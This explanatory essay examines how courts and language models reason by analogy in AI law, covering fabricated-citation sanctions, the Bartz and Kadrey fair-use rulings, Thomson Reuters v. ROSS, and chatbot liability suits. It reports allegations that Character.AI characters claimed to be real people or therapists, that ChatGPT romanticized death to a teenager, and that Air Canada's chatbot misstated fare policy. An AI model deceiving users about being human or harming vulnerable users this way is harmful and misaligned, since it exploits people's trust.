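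Even a good AI policy depends on lawyers reading the cases they cite. The lawyer in *Leiske*, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 employees and required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. Rollo left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not check them. The judge fined him $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its safeguards.

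Software can do some of the checking. CourtListener's free lookup tool matches citations against more than 18 million on record, which is enough to catch *Varghese* in seconds. It cannot assess whether a case supports the argument. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could, by inserting five kinds of error into excerpts from legal briefs and asking GPT-5 to find them with the help of legal databases and the web:

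| Error | Can a lookup catch it? | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | Yes | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the case | No, needs the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | No, needs the opinion | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | No, needs the official page numbers | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did poorly on page numbers mostly because free databases often leave out the official pagination. Catching 84% of misrepresented cases is impressive and much better than no check, but at that rate it would still miss about two of the thirteen in a brief like the one in *Grant*. Errors planted by researchers may also be easier to find than those a model makes when writing a persuasive argument. And the figures show only how many errors GPT-5 caught. A checker that flagged every citation would score 100%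 in each row and be useless, so a court would also need to know how often GPT-5 flags sound citations.

The sanctions record is weaker evidence about language models than people usually assume. A case enters the database only if a model made an error, a lawyer or litigant missed it, and a judge caught it and wrote about it. The database therefore omits careful lawyers who use bad models but may include careless lawyers who use excellent ones. The size of the penalty reflects candor, past conduct and the number of fabricated cases, none of which shows how well the model compares cases.

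False analogies do not appear in the record of sanctions. Castel noted that courts do not punish a lawyer for a merely incorrect statement of law or a long-shot theory. This is sensible, because the law would hardly develop if lawyers risked a fine whenever they lost an argument comparing a new situation with an old case. But it also means that a brief that describes real cases accurately and compares them badly breaks no rule. The opposing lawyer has to point out the difference that matters, and a person without a lawyer may not know that the difference exists.

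## Is training AI like teaching schoolchildren? A disputed comparison in copyright law

Judges also accuse each other of false analogies. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal trial court in northern California ruled two days apart on whether a company may train a language model on books without the authors' permission. Judge William Alsup compared the training to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison inapt. They largely agreed about how the technology works, but disagreed about which similarities and differences matter.

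### What fair use is for

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works. American law makes an exception for fair use, such as quoting a novel in a review. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The arguments in both cases centred on purpose and market effect.

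The purpose of the use favors a defendant if the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a different aim instead of replacing the original. On market effect, courts ask whether widespread copying of this kind would substantially reduce demand for the original. Both judges accepted that the exception should leave authors with an incentive to write, but disagreed about which threats to that incentive count.

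### Two rulings, two days apart

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and trained its models on a selection from both. The authors argued that the trained models would produce many new works that would compete with theirs, but they did not allege that Claude gave its users copies or close imitations of their books.

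In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Alsup assumed that training would lead to a flood of competing works but held that this made no difference. He wrote that the authors suing Anthropic might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". He read the Copyright Act as meant to advance original works and "not to protect authors against competition". He ruled that the training was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for stocking a permanent library with pirated copies.

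In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison in the introduction to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He wrote that teaching children with books "is not remotely like using books to create a product" that lets one person generate "countless competing works" with very little time or creativity. He called the harm from such competition market dilution and expected it to defeat fair use in many cases.

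Meta won anyway. Chhabria rejected the two other theories the authors mainly relied on, that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that they had lost licensing fees. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales. To succeed on dilution, they would have needed evidence that Llama could write competing books, that those books took sales from theirs, and that training on copyrighted books made the harm worse.

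Chhabria's discussion of dilution is *obiter*, because Meta would have won without it, while Alsup's remark about schoolchildren supports his ruling on market effect. Neither decision binds any other judge. A lawyer or language model that cites *Kadrey* as holding that training on books is legal, or that it is illegal, misrepresents the case. Chhabria wrote that it establishes only that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments and did not gather evidence for the right one.

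### The argument, premise by premise

Alsup's comparison needs four premises, and the judges part ways on two of them.

| Premise | Alsup | Chhabria |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Children and models both use books to become able to write new works | True only loosely, because a model does not read as a person does |
| Reason for the rule | Copyright rewards original work and does not shield authors from competition | Copyright preserves people's incentive to create, so sales lost to substitutes count |
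| Difference in scale | Assumes an explosion of competing works | One user can generate in little time what would take human authors far longer |
| Does scale affect the reason? | No, because competition of this kind does not count | Yes, because a large enough flood removes the incentive |

Alsup therefore did not overlook the number of competing works, although his critics sometimes write as if he had. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, calls the comparison absurd because of AI's speed, scale and ability to memorize and reproduce works. The objection about reproduction does not fit *Bartz*, because nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup wrote that such an allegation would make a different case. The objections about speed and scale matter only if he was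 wrong about the reason for the rule.

Alsup therefore cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind both judges. Accolade had copied Sega's game programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court treated this as fair use even though the new games competed with Sega's. Chhabria distinguished *Sega* and a later case like it on the ground that the competing products there gained nothing from the creative expression in the copied works. Language models do gain from that expression. Alsup's account of the facts supports this distinction, since he wrote that Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' most highly because of their creative expression.

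The distinction separates language models from the copying in *Sega*, but not from schoolchildren. A child who reads good novels also learns from their expression, and nobody thinks the child owes the novelists a fee. Chhabria's argument therefore also depends on scale. He argues that a model benefits from the authors' expression and turns that benefit into more competing books than any pupil could write.

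The number of competing books alone seems a weaker reason to reject the comparison than the effect on authors' incentives to write. Schools teach millions of children, and nearly every novelist who competes with the plaintiffs learned to write partly by reading other people's books. But those competitors are authors too, and the prospect of selling books gives them a reason to write. Machine-written books can take sales from human authors without rewarding any other author.

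The dispute still depends on what copyright is for. Chhabria described copyright's main concern as the incentive for human beings to create, but he also quoted the Supreme Court's statement that copyright aims at the broad public availability of literature, music and the other arts. Cheap machine-written books might increase that availability while weakening the incentive. Anyone who thinks the supply of books matters most has some reason to side with Alsup, but the comparison with schoolchildren can't establish which aim matters more.

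Other critics doubt the theory of dilution itself. Meta and a group of law professors argued that only infringing outputs should count as harm. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of one by a human author has still replaced one book with the other. The Mass Law Blog suggests that Congress could handle such broad dangers better, for example through collective licensing. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) argues that the evidence so far suggests AI does more to enhance human research and creativity than to replace it. The *Kadrey* record was too thin to test that factual claim.

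The harm would also vary by author. Chhabria thought that a flood of AI-generated books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected gardening guides and news to suffer more than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. This harm may therefore be a reason to reject the comparison with teaching schoolchildren in a little-known romance writer's case but not in Silverman's.

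### When scale helped the AI company

In *Bartz*, the authors who sued had themselves compared training a model to training a person to read and write, and concluded that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that nobody can make people pay each time they reread a book, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

In *Kadrey*, law professors who supported the authors made a similar argument about purpose. They argued that if a model trains on a book much as a person reads it, then Meta used the books for the same purpose as any reader, and its use was not transformative. Chhabria considered a version in which a professor copies a book for a student, who then does great things with what it contains. He thought the comparison failed because a model learns from a text by predicting a missing word, checking the guess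 and repeating this billions or trillions of times. He also noted that the professor helps one student, while Meta built a tool that anyone can use to create new work.

The difference in scale counted in Meta's favor on the question of purpose and against it on market effect. These results are consistent, because a tool that helps millions of people write is more clearly a new kind of thing than a copied textbook, and helping that many people write also means it can displace more books. A program that compared the two situations by listing their differences, as CATO did, would have to record scale separately for each issue, favoring a different side each time.

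### A search engine trained on Westlaw

The appeals court decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (2026) concerns a different kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. ROSS, a startup, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million judgments. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes.

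Anyone may copy the judgments, but Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, declined to decide fair use without a trial. He revised that ruling in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), finding that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although ROSS had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use because ROSS aspired to be a direct competitor and used them for a highly similar purpose. ROSS had advertised its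 product against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched.

The opinion also distinguishes ROSS's product from generative AI because the search engine returned passages from existing judgments and created no new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to make this distinction, and that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

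ROSS was both nongenerative and a direct competitor with a similar purpose, but a future tool may be only one of these. Suppose a company trains a language model on Westlaw's headnotes to write summaries of judgments, which it sells to Westlaw's customers. The model is generative, but the company should probably still lose under the court's stated reason. A nongenerative program that learned from the same headnotes to sort a hospital's mail would not compete with Westlaw. Whether a tool writes new text matters mainly as evidence of whether its purpose differs from that of the copied work.

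Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's trial ruling in 2025 on both grounds. He thought a better comparison for Claude was an imagined tool that trains on judgments, briefs and articles and answers legal questions with new writing. He cited *White v. West* (2014) as a finding of fair use "on facts much like those". But in *White*, Westlaw and a rival had put lawyers' briefs into searchable databases that generated no text, and in that respect the case resembles ROSS more than Claude. The result in *White* probably differed from Bibas's because lawyers write briefs to win cases, not to sell research, whereas Thomson Reuters wrote its headnotes to help lawyers find law, which was also ROSS's business.

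Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning in the appeal ruling is bad news for developers of language models. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If that objection is right, many headnotes that closely track a judgment have no copyright protection, so copying them requires no fair use defense.

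On October 7, ROSS asked for time until November 3 to seek rehearing of the ruling by the court's full bench, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS then filed the petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question."

### Four ways a comparison fails

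These disputes contain examples of four kinds of false analogy, and each requires a language model to notice something different.

Surface likeness often comes from a shared word. Children and models both "learn" from books, and ROSS and Anthropic both "trained AI" on other people's text. In *Bartz*, the authors and the judge drew opposite conclusions from the same likeness between training and learning, a good sign that the likeness alone supports neither. A model has to restate the comparison without the shared word and check whether the argument still holds. Alsup's comparison without "learn" is between a pupil reading a book and a company copying millions of books to adjust the numbers in a program. The reason for the ROSS decision is the same without "AI", since a publisher that paid people to copy the headnotes into a rival printed digest would also be competing for the same customers.

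An analogy can also rest on a real likeness and ignore a difference that defeats it. On Chhabria's account of copyright, the schoolchildren comparison fails this way because it ignores scale. Even the models of 2025 listed differences perfectly when Zhang and colleagues gave them the factors, but a model also has to connect scale to the market for books, recognize that scale favors the other side on the question of purpose, and see that an author who relies on it needs sales evidence.

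Some comparisons fail because they describe the earlier case too broadly or too narrowly, as the snail in the ginger beer illustrates. If the ROSS decision means that training AI on copyrighted text is never fair use, it rules out fair use for Claude as well as for ROSS's search engine. If it concerns only search engines trained on Westlaw headnotes, it does not cover a company that trains a medical search tool on a rival's summaries of clinical trials and sells it to that rival's customers. The most defensible reading lies between these and covers copying a competitor's material to build a product with a highly similar purpose. To find that reading, a model has to identify which facts the court's reason depends on, then vary the others and check whether the result should change. HYPO similarly tested its arguments with hypotheticals.

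The last kind of failure occurs when the reason behind an accepted practice no longer holds. Courts have seldom worried about new works that merely resemble the original because, Chhabria explains, a defendant has usually made a single work, which takes few sales from the original. Earlier digital tools, such as Google Books, could at most give people access to the original works, in part or in full. Courts can no longer assume the harm will be small when a tool can produce millions of competing books. Chhabria wrote that Meta was "robotically applying concepts from previous cases" when it argued that such harm could not count because it never had before.

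Trial judges cannot discard a binding precedent because its reason seems out of date, and Chhabria distinguished *Sega* rather than rejecting it. Alsup would presumably reply that the rule never depended on how much competition there was, in which case its reason still holds. To assess such a dispute, a model has to identify an assumption that older opinions may never state, because nobody doubted it at the time, and then find out whether it is still true. If thousands of older opinions give no weight to dilution, a model may treat it as legally irrelevant, much as Doyle and Tucker suspect that majority rules interfere with minority ones.

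### Would a model reject the comparison its user prefers?

A lawyer for an AI company will probably ask a model to develop the schoolchildren comparison, and a lawyer for authors will ask it to attack the comparison. The model can write both briefs competently, and advocates are entitled to ask for them. The danger arises when someone asks for neutral advice in a question that already contains the comparison. Models complied when they should have declined in *Mata* and in the abstention tests, but those results do not show how a model handles a plausible comparison with a hidden defect, which is the harder problem.

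The two California orders suggest a way to test this. A researcher could give a model the same facts three times and ask each time whether the training harms the market for the authors' books. In one version the user says that training is like teaching children, in another that it is like running a factory that turns out imitations, and in the third the user makes no comparison. If the answers change to match the user's comparison, the model has adopted the analogy without examining it.

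The researcher would then change one fact at a time, for example by limiting the tool to ten books a year. A model that reasons like Chhabria should then find much less harm, while one that reasons like Alsup should find that the limit makes no difference. Either result would be defensible if the model states the view of copyright behind it and keeps to that view when the user's wording changes. The researcher could also ask about purpose instead of market effect, to see whether the model can reverse which side scale favors.

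Recent models were probably trained on many discussions of *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, so changing the parties' names would not be enough to stop them from reproducing one judge's conclusion. The test would need a dispute with the same structure in another field. For example, a firm could copy thousands of chess coaches' lesson notes to build a program that teaches chess, and its customers could compare the program to a pupil who becomes a coach.

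## Is a chatbot a product? Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, over the death of her son. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after using the app heavily for ten months. The two copyright judges could start from a statute that lists four factors, but Garcia had nothing so specific to rely on. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the suit a case of first impression, meaning that no court had answered its question before. Both sides therefore argued from cases about other things, including video games, social media and a ride-hailing app.

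### The mother's account and her claims

The facts come from Judge Anne Conway's 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. They are unproven. The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the suit at the outset, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's plausible allegations are true.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one character, and he withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone on February 23, 2024. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died. (The order misprints the year of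 his death as 2025.)

The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Its characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and showed the dots that messaging apps display while a person types. Many insisted they were real people, and some presented themselves as therapists.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had built an earlier chatbot. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, while a negligence claim requires proof of carelessness. The defendants argued that the app was a service, so strict liability did not apply, and that the First Amendment barred every claim because the characters' messages were speech.

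### Mushrooms, flight charts, a bail score and a speed filter

American courts developed strict liability for things like cars and water heaters, but have long refused to extend it to ideas. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the plaintiffs' complaint was about the book's contents, not its paper and binding. The court feared that authors and publishers would hold back ideas if they had to pay for every injury their mistakes caused.

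The plaintiffs in *Winter* had a good analogy to aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. A chart, like a mushroom guide, is printed information that people trust with their lives. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. It added, outside its holding, that software which fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

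One of the chart cases, *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), makes the line less clear than that answer suggests. The information on the chart was correct, but the chart was defective because its two views of an airport approach seemed to share a scale and did not, which misled the pilots. The chart's maker was liable for how it presented true information, which is close to what Garcia alleged about characters that talked like people.

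In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), June Rodgers sued the foundation that developed the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm New Jersey judges used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. She sued after a man released a few days earlier killed her son. The Third Circuit held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law because nobody distributed it commercially and because it was neither a physical object nor much like one. The court reasoned that information and recommendations are not products, and that treating them as products would raise free-speech problems. The decision is non-precedential, so even later Third Circuit panels are not bound by it.

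Plaintiffs in app cases rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a high-speed car crash in Wisconsin shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding. Snap relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's posts. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the statute did not apply, because the parents objected to Snap's own design and not to anything a user had posted.

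*Lemmon* is easy to misrepresent. The claim was for negligent design, and the court decided only that Section 230 did not block it. The case is real, but a brief would be wrong to cite it for the rule that apps are products under strict liability.

### A product, as far as the design goes

Conway cited none of these cases in her product ruling, but she used closely related ones. The Florida Supreme Court has adopted a standard statement of strict liability that gives examples of products but does not define the word. In new situations, that court considers the purpose of strict liability and decisions from other states, and Conway did the same.

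Garcia faced decisions holding that video games, films and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* were not products where the alleged harm came from their ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the Sixth Circuit distinguished the physical container of an idea, which can be a product, from the idea itself. *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) supported Garcia. The plaintiff, who was hit by a Lyft driver, alleged that the app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed. Courts had split over social media. One California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state found that some features of social media platforms were similar enough to physical goods to count as products.

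Conway applied that distinction to Garcia's allegations. Garcia objected to what the characters had written about sex and suicide, but also to the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in it, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions within it.

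Her explanation is the weak part of the ruling. She reasoned that even if the conversations harmed Sewell, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That would turn almost any harmful content into a design defect. The mushroom guide could only injure readers because of choices the publisher made, such as which text to print, yet the court in *Winter* ruled for the publisher. The line between design and content works well for an age check, which is the same whatever the characters write, but badly for a character that denies being a machine, because the developer designed that behavior and the user encounters it only as words.

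The cases supporting Conway also carried little precedential weight. *Brookes* is a trial court decision. In *T.V. v. Grindr*, which she also cited, a magistrate judge had recommended treating a dating app as a product, but the parties ended the case before any district judge adopted the recommendation, as she noted in a footnote. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her limit on the holding in full, but its title is much broader than what she decided.

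Most of the other claims survived too. Garcia argued that Character Technologies had taken on a duty to protect her son, much as a hospital does for a patient in its custody. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for that comparison. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it, and that rule was enough without the analogy. Conway rejected outright only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

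Google compared itself to Twitter in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided terrorists merely by letting them use the same service as everyone else. Conway distinguished the case because Google had supplied computing power that only sophisticated customers could get and had tailored it to Character Technologies. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that this point could look quite different once the parties had produced evidence.

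### Is the output speech?

The defendants' best argument was that courts have dismissed similar claims for decades. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes their motion, in which they said courts have "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss suits over harmful media, including media that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a close example, a California court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

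Character Technologies defended its users' right to receive the messages instead of its own right to publish them. Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a lecturer convicted of giving out contraceptives and a beer seller who had challenged a law against selling to young men. She also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a case about a talking cat, in a footnote saying that the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights.

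Conway then rejected the defendants' comparison of chatbots with video games and social media because they had not explained in what respect chatbots resemble those protected media. She wrote that her decision "turns on how Character A.I. is similar" to them, not on whether it is, and this reasoning applies to every analogy in this field. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so a defendant who relies on *Brown* has to show that a chatbot communicates ideas too.

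To decide whether the characters' output was speech, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett suggested that an algorithm may carry out a person's choice to exclude a message, but that when a language model is told to remove "hateful" posts, perhaps no person has made that choice. Conway thought the characters' output was more like the second case, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech.

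FIRE calls this analysis cursory, with some justification. Barrett was asking whether the platform had made a choice of its own, but Character Technologies was relying on its users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign government propaganda, and it did so without asking whether the senders had any rights. The users' interest might therefore count even if no human chose the words. But people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, and nobody has settled whether that difference matters.

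In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders, or only some marriages. But protecting the output would not end every claim, since people can sue over libel and fraud, which also consist of words.

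Conway thus declined to decide, on the information she had, whether chatbot output is speech. Lawyers who cite *Garcia* for the rule that it is not speech, and models that repeat them, misstate the ruling.

### A settlement, then dozens more lawsuits

The case ended without a trial. On January 7, 2026, Garcia and all the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her May 2025 order is one trial judge's view of unproved allegations, which other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

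In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, summarizes their product theory as the familiar claim that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. One allegation, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, is that OpenAI already had technology that could stop a conversation, and used it when people asked for copyrighted material but not when they talked about harming themselves. This fits Conway's distinction well because it is a complaint about a feature, regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI responded that Adam's misuse of the platform was to blame, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT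 Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025).

A judge then combined *Raine* with similar suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order that paused them until a single trial judge could take them over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order and the motion behind it. The motion covered eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December 1, 2026, there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same article describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in the cases. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and the families argue that decisions such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in a product.

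A California ruling gives OpenAI some support. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims against social media companies but allowed a negligence claim over the design of their platforms. If Schulman takes the same view, the families will lose their strict liability claims but keep a negligence claim, which requires them to prove carelessness. Kuhl's ruling does not bind him because she is also a trial judge.

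Other rulings in 2026 dealt with narrower matters:

- In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) gives his reason, that related cases in state court would not resolve every claim.
- The same month, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

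Neither judge had to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech.

Both questions may come up again in Florida, where the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

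Lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, suggest a different comparison. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty people who were present sued in September 2026, months after seven families had sued OpenAI for not alerting the police about the alleged shooter. The obvious precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That duty rests on the therapist's special relationship with the patient and ability to judge the danger. Whether a company that screens millions of conversations by software has either depends on how its monitoring compares with a therapist's work, not on whether its chatbot is a product.

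### How the factors decide the outcome

HYPO and CATO could compare trade-secret cases because Ashley and his colleagues had already listed the facts that matter. Nobody has made such a list for chatbots. The author drew the candidate factors below from the cases above to show why the choice of factors matters. No court has adopted the list.

| Candidate factor (the author's) | Favors | Where it appears |
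|---|---|---|
| **Sold:** the company distributed it commercially to the public | Product | *Winter*, *Brookes*, *Garcia*; missing in *Rodgers* |
| **Feature:** something other than the words contributed to the harm | Product | *Brookes*, *Garcia* |
| **Ideas:** the harm came through information or expression | Not a product | *Winter*, *Rodgers*, *Garcia* |
| **Author:** a person wrote the words that did the harm | Not a product | *Winter* |

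Suppose, for simplicity, that *Winter* and *Brookes* both bind the court. Under Horty's account of precedent, the answer in *Garcia* then depends on which factors the person coding the case includes.

| Factors coded for *Garcia* | What the precedents require |
|---|---|
| Sold, Ideas | Not a product, because *Winter* was the same |
| Sold, Feature, Ideas | Neither result; *Winter* had no Feature and *Brookes* had no Ideas |
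| Sold, Feature (age-check claim alone) | A product, because *Brookes* was the same |
| Sold, Ideas, with Author added to the list | Depends on the reason for *Winter* |

The facts of the case are the same in every row. In the last row, *Winter* has a human author and *Garcia* does not, since no person wrote the characters' messages. If the court's reason in *Winter* was that harm through ideas falls outside strict liability, the app is still not a product. If the reason was that liability would make human authors hold back their ideas, the lack of a human author matters and the *Garcia* court could decide either way. The *Winter* opinion contains support for both readings, as opinions often do.

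Conway coded the claims separately. The claim about age checks goes in the third row, where the chatbot counts as a product, and the claim about messages on suicide goes in the first row, where it doesn't. This is a sensible way to handle a mixed case, but the allegations about human mannerisms have no row of their own.

One way to place them is to vary the facts, as HYPO did. The first variation is a companion that insists it is human but talks only about gardening. If a lonely teenager would still come to depend on it, the pretense does harm by itself and belongs under Feature. The second is a novel that prints the dialogue from Sewell's conversations. If a reader would have suffered the same harm, Ideas is the better description. Psychologists could give evidence on whether the teenager would come to depend on the companion, and a jury might have heard some if *Garcia* had gone to trial.

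The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, shows how hard the sorting can be. His family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it romanticized death when it described how ancient Stoics died. A history of Rome might contain similar passages, and its publisher would have a strong defense under *Winter*. The family also alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. A book cannot do either, so *Winter* offers little guidance on a program that could have.

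### An airline's chatbot needed no new law

Some chatbot cases need no comparison. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

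In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. A business that carelessly gives a customer inaccurate information must pay for the resulting loss if the customer reasonably relied on it. Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 in total with interest and fees.

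Air Canada made the only strange analogy when it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. It made no difference whether the chatbot was a product, an employee or a publication, because the result would have been the same for a wrong sentence on an ordinary web page.

This route is open in some of the American cases too. Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive trade practices law survived because she alleged that characters had told users they were real people. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A court can decide whether such a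 statement was false without first deciding what kind of thing ChatGPT is.

Misrepresentation law doesn't cover every harm a chatbot might cause, though. Moffatt lost money because he believed a false statement, when the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's site. Mathias Habib's family could blame ChatGPT for what it allegedly told him about Seneca even if all of it was true. A lawyer who cited *Moffatt* to show that companies are liable for whatever harm their chatbots do would be stretching a case about inaccurate information to cover harm that doesn't depend on inaccuracy.

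### A fluent brief for each side

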